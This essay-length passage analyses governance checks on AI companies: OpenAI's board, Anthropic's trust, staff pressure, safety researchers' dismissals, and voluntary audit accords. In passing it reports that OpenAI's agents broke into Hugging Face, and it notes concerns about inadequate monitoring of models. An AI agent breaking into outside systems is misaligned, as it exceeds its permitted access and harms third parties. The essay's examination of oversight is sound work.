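The threat of dismissal does not seem to have restrained Altman much even before it was tested. OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board, and Altman looked into having Toner removed. The directors probably lost more by giving up their seats than they did when the threat failed, because as board members they could have voted against the restructuring. In that respect the attempt to dismiss Altman most likely backfired, though how much depends on whether the directors would have resisted investors any longer than they resisted the staff.

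## Other checks put to the same test: Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's staff

People have also relied on bodies other than OpenAI's old board to restrain an AI company. Anthropic gave the job to outside trustees, who can elect most of its directors. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had more power over the company than its directors did, which raises the question of whether they could use that power for safety.

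### Four conditions

The 2023 case suggests four conditions that a check on an AI company must meet:

- The people who hold it learn what they need to know.
- They can agree to act.
- Their decision binds the company.
- The company's key people and suppliers cannot undo the decision by leaving.

OpenAI's directors had poor information and barely managed to agree. Their decision was legally binding, but the staff forced its reversal by threatening to leave.

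A board with an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the four conditions, independently of the others, would have only a 41 per cent chance of meeting them all.

These conditions come from the dismissal of a chief executive, so they may be too strict for smaller decisions. Few employees would resign because a board delayed one product by a month, for example. A body that does not meet them all could still do some good.

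### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its founders thought this was not enough, because the law lets directors balance profit against the public's interests but makes them accountable only to stockholders. They therefore created a trust with five trustees and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, that has no economic value but lets the trust elect directors.

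*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's Class T stock as electing a gradually increasing number of directors. By October 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had studied the company's certificate of incorporation.

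Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that this was the week of the third anniversary of Altman's dismissal, and asked who at Anthropic "actually gets to say no".

New shareholders gain little control over Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The other voting shareholders divide the rest, so the founders can elect every director whom the trust does not choose. The founders hold their share through a company, and the share disappears once that company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

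### Who the trustees have been

When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, all five trustees had some documented tie to EA:

- Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had advised Open Philanthropy.
- Zach Robinson was interim head of the American arm of Effective Ventures.
- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, had been a managing director of GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had supported.
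- Jason Matheny had been the first director of Toner's research centre at Georgetown, which Open Philanthropy paid to set up.

Only Shah is still on the trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists three other current members: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026; and Stubbs, who joined in October. That left one seat empty.

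The empty seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January, and by August he had left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees are meant to be independent of management, and that independence is harder to rely on if their next job may be in management, though nobody has suggested that Cuéllar did anything wrong as a trustee.

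With Christiano gone, none of the four current trustees has made a career of AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing. A chief executive would find it hard to portray a former central banker as a zealot, the way OpenAI's defenders portrayed Toner and McCauley. But such trustees may be slower to recognise a technical danger, and will depend more on other people to explain it.

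### What the trustees know and whether they can act

The trust has at least one protection that OpenAI's directors seem to have lacked. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. It is unclear whether this duty covers releasing a new model, the kind of decision OpenAI's directors complained about.

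The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from them. But they have other work, and Shah and Fontaine both run large organisations. If the trustees came to distrust the chief executive, they would have less direct access to the facts than Toner did, because she sat on the board.

The trustees do have directors to help them. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, describes a board committee on safety and risk made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust chose both men. However, they are not its delegates and would have to decide for themselves in a dispute.

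Agreement is uncertain at both levels. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Fontaine joined. A trustee who wanted a confrontation might therefore soon be replaced.

The trust was entitled to choose a majority of Anthropic's board, but in early October 2026 its directors did not make up a majority. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trust had not yet replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, normally breaks ties. He presumably could not do so in a vote on his own dismissal, but three votes out of six would still not be enough to dismiss him.

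The trust could solve this by filling the seat. But it is surprising that the trust, whose main power is to elect directors, left one of its own four seats vacant for months after empty seats had caused trouble at OpenAI.

### Who can overrule the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes the more basic objection that Anthropic's stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

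Anthropic had disclosed from the start that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust became more powerful. It called this a failsafe, needed because the arrangement was an experiment. But it didn't give the percentages, so outsiders couldn't tell how strong the trust was.

Loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override the trust, since converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock needs the trust's consent. The power to do so must therefore be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint was public. On 22 October, with the listing a few weeks away, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of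 a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and reported that it could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

After reading the filing that came out four days later, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Some invented thresholds show how much help the founders might need if their 50.1 per cent counts towards the supermajority:

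| Share of all votes needed to change the trust | Share of the other votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| 67% | 34% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

This is a serious weakness in a dispute with the founders. Altman had no shareholder votes to use against OpenAI's board in 2023, so he had to rely on the staff and Microsoft. Dario Amodei belongs to a group that already has just over half the votes. If the staff took his side, many could vote their shares as well as threaten to leave.

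Anthropic's explanation, in the filing that KSL quotes, is that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the Class T stock went to someone who did not share the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's rules about its public benefit purpose.

There is a good case for allowing Anthropic's trust to be amended. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by legal scholars on what they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars warn that such guardians can harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, and a trust that nobody could amend might do great damage if its trustees were foolish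 or captured.

Shareholders can use their power to correct bad trustees to get rid of good ones too. A very high threshold for using it would reduce that danger and still let shareholders correct bad trustees. If Anthropic published the exact threshold, outsiders could at least judge whether it has struck a sensible balance.

Some critics think the trust is too strong. Kahn reports complaints that the trust and the founders' extra votes together leave public shareholders little say over the company's direction. These complaints are compatible with the complaint that the trust is weak, because it may be well protected against investors but poorly protected against the founders, who would be its most likely opponents in a dispute about safety.

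### Could Anthropic's people leave?

If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's staff could threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did. They might be more sympathetic to a decision made for safety, since they joined a company that advertises its caution. But OpenAI's charter also put its mission first, and some of its safety researchers signed the staff letter.

The stock market listing changes the staff's incentives in two ways. In 2023 OpenAI's employees were waiting for a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Anthropic's employees own shares with a market price. Those who have been able to sell some have less to fear from a collapse, while the others would see their losses on its first morning. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost shareholders $150 billion, six times Microsoft's lower estimate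 of the cost of hiring OpenAI's entire staff.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Amazon and Google both supply computing power to Anthropic and hold non-voting stock in it, so neither has quite the position that Microsoft had at OpenAI. A company with more than one supplier should more easily survive a quarrel with any of them. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, so nervous investors could not have made it run out of money within a week.

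As of early December 2026, the trust has not faced a public conflict comparable to OpenAI's. Anthropic (2026) describes it as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the trust has never publicly overruled the company's managers or been publicly defied by them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides agree, whether they settle their disagreements in private, or whether the trustees have never tried to stop anything.

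### The staff's power and the June 2024 letter

Employees have no formal authority over OpenAI, but they know far more than part-time directors about what the company is building. Their power to leave was enough to bring back the chief executive. It is harder to establish whether enough of them would ever use that power to make the company more careful.

In June 2024 some of them tried a gentler method. Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, reported on an open letter in which current and former employees of the two companies warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special forms of corporate governance were not enough to overcome them. They asked companies to:

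- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- promise not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

Thirteen people signed, including eleven current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously. Less than seven months earlier, about 745 OpenAI employees had signed the letter demanding that the board resign.

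The comparison is a little unfair, because the people behind the 2024 letter may not have been seeking hundreds of signatures. But the incentives were also very different. An employee who signed in 2023 sided with the managers and nearly all of their colleagues, and helped protect the value of their own equity, while one who signed by name in 2024 would have been criticising the managers almost alone. Each new signature in 2023 also made the next one safer, but the 2024 letter never had nearly enough signatures for that to happen.

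### Pressure on Brockman, and the dismissals of October 2026

Staff pressure has worked at least once since then. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe how employees got Brockman to give way. The account begins on 1 June 2026, when Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a company blog post on AI policy and politics. So employees can sometimes get one of the most senior people at OpenAI to back down without a crisis over who runs the company. If the dispute was mainly about politics, as the subject of the post suggests, it is weaker evidence that staff can influence safety decisions, because a company can change its political position far more easily than it can hold back a model.

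Four months later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation that OpenAI had asked for an independent review. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

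OpenAI said of the AI safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

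The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In a joint four-page letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model and said their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

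More details came out at the end of October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found self-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them.

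Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that builds dangerous technology needs to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can break the rules like anyone else. Disappearing messages are suspicious but do not prove a leak, since people also use them for ordinary privacy, as Sutskever did with his memo about Altman.

The dismissals probably weakened the staff as a check, whoever is right about them. Wang told her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If they believe her, fewer of them will speak up, and it will be harder for them to learn how many others agree. No revolt like the one over Altman's dismissal has become public, although OpenAI's managers gave as few details about these dismissals as the directors had given about his.

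Another account in the lawmakers' letter better shows what employees can do by themselves. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The two employees had the kind of information that Toner and McCauley complained of not getting, but they had no power to act on it.

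### How the three compare

| Condition | OpenAI's board in 2023 | Anthropic's trust in 2026 | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what they need to know | Poorly, because they relied on managers they distrusted | Partly, through advance notice of some decisions | Well, though each employee sees only part of the company |
| Can agree to act | Barely, with four votes of six | Unknown, with vacancies among both trustees and directors in October | Almost unanimously over Altman, but rarely over safety |
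| Decision binds the company | Yes | Through the directors it elects, unless shareholders override it | No |
| Others cannot undo it by leaving | No | Untested | Yes if most of them act together, but the company can dismiss individuals |

The old board had the authority to stop a model but little information and no influence over the people who built it. The staff had the information and influence but no such authority. The anonymous channel that the 2024 signatories asked for would have let employees inform directors without going through the chief executive, but it would not have made employees side with the directors.

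The staff's power may not last, because it depends on the company needing them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan works there or at OpenAI, a walkout will do less damage each year. A board could then dismiss a chief executive with less fear of an exodus, but employees would have much less leverage to stop a dangerous project.

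## What the episode implies for seeking influence through governance

Anyone who wants AI companies to be more careful, and has money or expertise to offer them, has to decide whether a seat on a board is worth having. Open Philanthropy decided in 2017 that it was. Supporters of the strategy seldom set out their reasoning in full, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. A few companies will have a great influence on how advanced AI turns out.
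2. Outsiders can get seats at those companies in return for money or credibility.
3. The people in the seats will learn what matters.
4. They will recognise when to act.
5. Their votes will bind the company.
6. What they achieve will outweigh the cost of supporting the company and keeping quiet about its faults.

Directors who are supposed to stop something need all six premises to be true, but a board seat can serve other purposes without all of them. Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to improve its understanding of AI research, help it get to know top researchers and put it in a better position to promote its ideas. A funder who wants only to learn and persuade doesn't need binding votes.

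### A few companies, and how to get a seat at one

Open Philanthropy's forecast that a few companies would matter greatly has held up well for nearly ten years. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its two favourites in 2017, still lead the field, together with Anthropic, which did not exist then. However, a funder relying on board seats for influence would soon have needed one at Anthropic as well.

Even an important company can be easy to replace. If OpenAI's directors had stopped dangerous work in 2023, it might only have moved to Microsoft, and competitors would have carried on too. Christiano offered an answer when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, writing that a leading developer can do a lot by itself, including slowing down when necessary, and can help prepare for coordination with others. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports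 that Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Such agreement would be hard to reach, but it seems more plausible than agreement across twenty companies.

Money is no longer a realistic way to get a seat on OpenAI's board. The $30 million that got Open Philanthropy a seat in 2017 is 0.0024 per cent of the company's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. Open Philanthropy's right to that seat had also lapsed well before November 2023, so a buyer would need to get permanent terms in writing.

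Credibility can still bring influence, since Christiano was appointed without a grant, though only as the attorneys general's deadline approached. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its agreement with California, describes the timing as looking more like a PR move than good governance. Even if that is too harsh, his reputation helped him fill a vacancy that public officials had done much to create.

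### What directors learn, and when they should act

Their board seats gave the old directors access that no outsider had. According to Transformer, Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that executives had told the board they couldn't trust Altman and had accused him of "psychological abuse." But the directors learned this because unhappy managers chose to talk, not because Altman kept them informed.

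If a company's safety staff and outside auditors report directly to a committee of directors, the chief executive has less control over what the directors hear. The directors would still owe the company confidentiality, so what they learned would be of little use to a movement or funder that had hoped to get information from them, unless the directors could act on it themselves.

It is harder to say when directors should act. Ann Skeet, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, sided with the directors in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023), arguing that directors of a nonprofit have cause to act if they think the chief executive is not fulfilling its mission. This seems right as a statement of their duty, but it gives a director little help with timing. The four directors acted on an accumulation of incidents, which made the dismissal look arbitrary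 to people who had not lived through them. If they had waited for an obvious danger, they might have learned of it too late.

Christiano now faces the same problem with much larger stakes. In September 2026 he estimated a 4 per cent risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the next year. In mid-November he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also said developers should immediately stop improving their training algorithms because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view.

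A director on OpenAI's safety committee thinks it is time to act, but he still needs to persuade his colleagues. The committee can hold back a model, though it is unclear whether it could order researchers to stop improving algorithms.

Defining the moment beforehand can make it easier to recognise. A reader who replied to Christiano's statement proposed explicit conditions for stopping, independent access to evidence, protection for dissenters and rules for starting again. Conditions like these would have helped the directors in 2023 by letting them point to a broken rule instead of a general impression. But managers who know the exact rules can do just enough to comply, and the old board's trouble with Altman was largely about conduct that would be hard to write a rule for.

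### Whether the vote binds

The directors' vote was legally binding, but the company reversed it within five days. Platformer concluded on the Monday of the crisis that the board was never going to win a fight with Altman, even if it had explained itself well, because he was popular and ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought to the staff. Scientific American described the new board as "entirely subordinate to Altman", and Altman as subordinate to the investors who had reinstated him.

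That second judgement came too early. In 2025 OpenAI's leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general, rather than the board, stopped them. Platformer's view may be right, but a single attempt by directors who made so many mistakes is only weak evidence for it, as the earlier example with Bayes' rule showed.

Supporters of the strategy could also argue that a board may find it easier to sustain smaller decisions, such as a delay or an inquiry. If so, a modest version of the premise would still hold, but no AI company's board is known to have imposed such a measure against the chief executive's wishes.

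### The price of a seat

Skeet thought the directors were right to act but criticised Toner's paper, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. In Skeet's view, a director who writes about the company can violate the duty of loyalty, and Toner should have resigned if she felt strongly about publishing. If Skeet is right, people who join a board to make AI safer have to give up criticising the company in public, one of the few ways they could pursue that goal without a seat.

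Her argument would be stronger at an ordinary company. Honest research on how AI companies can make credible promises might well serve a charity with OpenAI's mission. But Altman's complaint had some merit, because the paper could have harmed the charity's main asset during a federal investigation.

Christiano's public call for a halt to algorithm research shows that someone can hold a governance seat and still speak publicly. He is better placed to do so than Toner was because he criticized the industry as a whole, doesn't sit on the company's own board, and held opinions that OpenAI knew about when it appointed him. It is too early to know whether OpenAI will tolerate his criticism for long.

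Supporting a company can also do harm if the support brings dangerous AI closer. In an online debate about the 2017 grant, one defender supposed that it had made the AI race 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, and called this an amazingly good trade. A critic thought a speed-up of 0.1 per cent might outweigh the same gain, though a decent counterargument could have changed his mind.

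These two people may not have disagreed, since the same person could accept a speed-up of 0.001 per cent and refuse one of 0.1 per cent. If advanced AI was otherwise 20 years away, the first would bring it forward by less than two hours and the second by about a week.

The money alone may have had an effect in that range, but the people whom the grant encouraged to work at OpenAI could have had a much larger one. The lowest guess is that staff with EA or similar motives sped up advanced AI by six months. If the grant was responsible for just a twentieth of that, it sped up advanced AI by nine days, which is more than the critic was willing to accept. Nobody has measured how many people joined because a funder they respected had vouched for the company, and the verdict on the grant depends heavily on that number.

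The gains are just as hard to establish. The most concrete gain that anyone credited to the grant was the computing power promised to the Superalignment team, and its connection to the grant was doubtful.

### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley (2024) drew the broadest lesson. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, published in The Economist that May, they wrote that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure would be a blueprint for other AI companies. Their experience convinced them instead that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They thought that if any company could have governed itself successfully, it was OpenAI, and they wanted governments to start building effective regulation at once.

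Others had reached the same conclusion within weeks of the crisis:

- Three legal scholars, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, wrote that a society wanting to slow AI down would have to do it through top-down government regulation.
- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told GZERO Media that deciding which risks are acceptable takes public research and scrutiny, and that she hoped the crisis would show the need for democratic governance.
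- A corporate governance expert thought it inevitable that AI's risks would require public governance, as reported by Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*.

Taylor and Summers, both directors at the time, replied to Toner and McCauley in the same magazine four days later and rejected their account of events at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they cited the findings of the WilmerHale review and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They also said they regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined.

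The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus took Toner's side in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argued that the old directors had shown good faith by giving up their seats once nearly all the employees threatened to leave, because directors who didn't care whether OpenAI survived would have let it collapse.

Toner and McCauley concluded only that self-governance is unreliable. A single failure under realistic conditions is decent evidence of that, though it would be poor evidence that such boards always fail. Their conclusion doesn't depend on why the board dismissed Altman. Taylor and Summers had a point about the dismissal, since if it was not over a safety decision, Altman's return was not a case of profit overriding one. Employees might also have behaved differently if the board had shown them a dangerous model. Taylor and Summers's good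 opinion of Altman doesn't answer the conclusion either, because a safeguard that works only while the chief executive is forthcoming is unreliable in the way Toner and McCauley described.

The claim that OpenAI was the best possible case is easier to doubt. OpenAI had unusual legal protection for its mission, but it also paid its employees in shares of its future profits and depended on one supplier for computing power. A company with the same legal protection and less of that dependence might govern itself better.

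The events of November 2023 do supply a good argument for law, and it does not depend on OpenAI being the best case. The employees' threat worked because leaving for Microsoft would have taken them out of the charity's reach. A law that applied to every American AI company would still have covered them at Microsoft. They could have escaped it only by moving abroad or persuading politicians to change it. The industry has plenty of money to spend on persuading politicians, so law is also vulnerable to the pressure that defeated the board, but it is much harder to overturn in five days.

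### Tallinn, Wei Dai and the case for keeping seats

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had put millions of dollars into EA-linked nonprofits and AI startups. In November 2023 he told the news site Semafor that the crisis highlighted "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. Semafor presented him as questioning whether companies should run on EA principles at all. One reader objected that he had only said these mechanisms were not enough, an interpretation closer to his words.

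The remark carries some weight because it came from someone who had backed such companies. A person can accept it and still want the schemes to exist, just as people keep locks that a determined burglar could break. Tallinn also noted that people betting on future events in a prediction market judged the crisis bad for AI risk. That was weak support, because a small and unrepresentative group can easily move such a market.

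Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, questioned effective altruists' methods. It seemed to him that they had tried to "play politics" with Altman by backing him with money and credibility before they had good reason to trust him, mostly refraining from criticising OpenAI, and then dismissing him without warning or a chance to justify himself. He wasn't sure whether they should play politics better, act more on principle, or combine the two. He also thought they might have done about as well as anyone could from a weak position. He complained that the insiders best able to answer were not talking, though the trial has since changed that to some degree.

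Branwen thought the directors were in a weak position. That is probably true of their chances of keeping Altman out, but it doesn't excuse their avoidable mistakes or their failure to try a smaller step than dismissal.

A more principled approach would have started years earlier. Someone in the same discussion suggested that effective altruists could have publicly made their support for OpenAI conditional on being free to criticise it, and reminded people of this condition by criticising the company. The same person thought that OpenAI could have adopted a policy of letting current and former employees criticise it, so that the public would have understood why Anthropic's founders left. Another suggestion was to withhold support altogether and press for regulation from outside.

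The proposal to make criticism a condition looks like the best of these. In 2017 OpenAI was a small nonprofit whose leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about much, so they might well have accepted it as a minor concession. By 2023, a director's critical paper would have been normal. The condition would not have won the directors any support among the staff, but employees who had heard criticism of Altman for years might have found his dismissal less bewildering.

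Other people concluded that seats remain worth having even if they cannot force a decision. The day after the dismissal, one supporter of the 2017 grant worried that Altman might start a less careful laboratory, or return and remove the safety-minded directors. He still thought it was good for such people to have some influence over OpenAI, though he thought the dismissal might have been a tactical mistake. His second fear came true within four days. Christiano made a similar judgment in 2026, when he wrote that he could offer the safety committee "expertise and assistance in a critical moment".

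A seat used this way requires little legal power, but it works only if managers listen. The record at OpenAI is discouraging. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that the company dissolved in about two years, including its Preparedness team, which it closed shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders may not see when persuasion works, because they don't hear about a risky plan that managers drop after a private conversation. For the same reason, supporters can credit a seat with achievements nobody can check. Christiano's standard that outsiders should judge companies by behaviour they can verify is also a sensible one for judging his seat.

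### What the crisis cost effective altruism

People began blaming effective altruism before Altman was reinstated. In *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, published on the Monday of the crisis, Roberts (2023) linked the dismissal to the collapse of FTX a year earlier and called it a safe bet that the movement would become even less popular. He quoted Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "just torched $80B of value" and investors would sue. "Decel" is a slur for people who want to slow technology down.

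The Logic's *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal* reported that Gomez, who runs OpenAI's competitor Cohere, criticised effective altruism in a letter to his staff. In The Wall Street Journal, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) treated the crisis as a sign of the movement's influence and of the divisions it had caused at AI companies. Platformer had some sympathy for the board but said the affair had made people who worry about AI safety look like "laughingstocks". In January, Fortune (2024) used OpenAI to illustrate a different failing, that effective altruism often loses to market forces even among its adherents.

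These critics could not all be right, since Armstrong blamed effective altruists for having enough power to wreck a company, while Fortune thought they had shown too little to change one. The loss of the $80 billion was also brief, because the tender offer at about that valuation resumed once Altman returned.

The movement's defenders can fairly say that the movement did not decide to dismiss Altman. Half the votes came from directors who were not EA-linked, no EA funder held a seat, and nobody has produced evidence that an EA organisation asked for the dismissal. Roberts conceded that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed.

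This defence is historically accurate, but it did little to protect the movement's reputation. The public was never likely to distinguish between a decision by the movement and one by people from it. Anyone who helps to place sympathetic people on boards should therefore expect to share the blame for those people's decisions, without having any control over them. The sixth premise should include this drawback, which Open Philanthropy did not mention when it explained the grant.

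It is difficult to say how much lasting damage the crisis did to effective altruism, because the collapse of FTX had already hurt the movement badly and OpenAI's executives were trying to distance themselves from it before the board dismissed Sam Altman. The crisis did not permanently shut people with EA ties out of AI companies. OpenAI appointed one in September 2026, when it needed somebody whose concern about safety was beyond doubt.

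### Law and outside audit in late 2026

In a 2024 talk, Toner suggested alternatives to trusting a company's own board. She called for outside audits of leading AI companies and for incident reporting like that used after plane crashes, OODA Loop reported. Such reporting would collect data on what went wrong when, for example, someone used AI in a cyberattack.

American AI companies have since promised part of this. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor to assess it. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers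 and make sure the company fixes any problems.

In early December the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is less firm, as the White House says each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that January date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

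All of this is voluntary. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, a position Toner and McCauley had argued against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under the accord, an auditor who reported straight to the directors of 2023 could have told them which models had gone through a safety review, and they would not have needed Murati's screenshots. But the auditor could only report, so if the chief executive resisted, the directors would still have had to decide what to do and uphold that decision while the same employees were free to leave. Outside audit under the accord is therefore less of an alternative to board seats than it sounds, because it relies on directors to act on what the auditor finds.

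Binding law is more limited. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company urged Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits, and that the company's own reforms are still voluntary. California's attorney general is investigating the break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such investigations can lead to penalties and reveal facts, but they usually start after something has gone wrong.

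Law could also strengthen board seats instead of replacing them. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* discusses making a board committee on safety and security mandatory at AI startups. OpenAI already has one, partly because two attorneys general insisted on conditions for it. If every leading company had to have such a committee, employees who disliked their committee's decisions could not escape oversight by moving to a competitor. The committees would still need members who understand the technology and are willing to say no, and outsiders would need a way to tell whether they ever do. The five commitments the companies made in December do not include publishing the auditors' findings.
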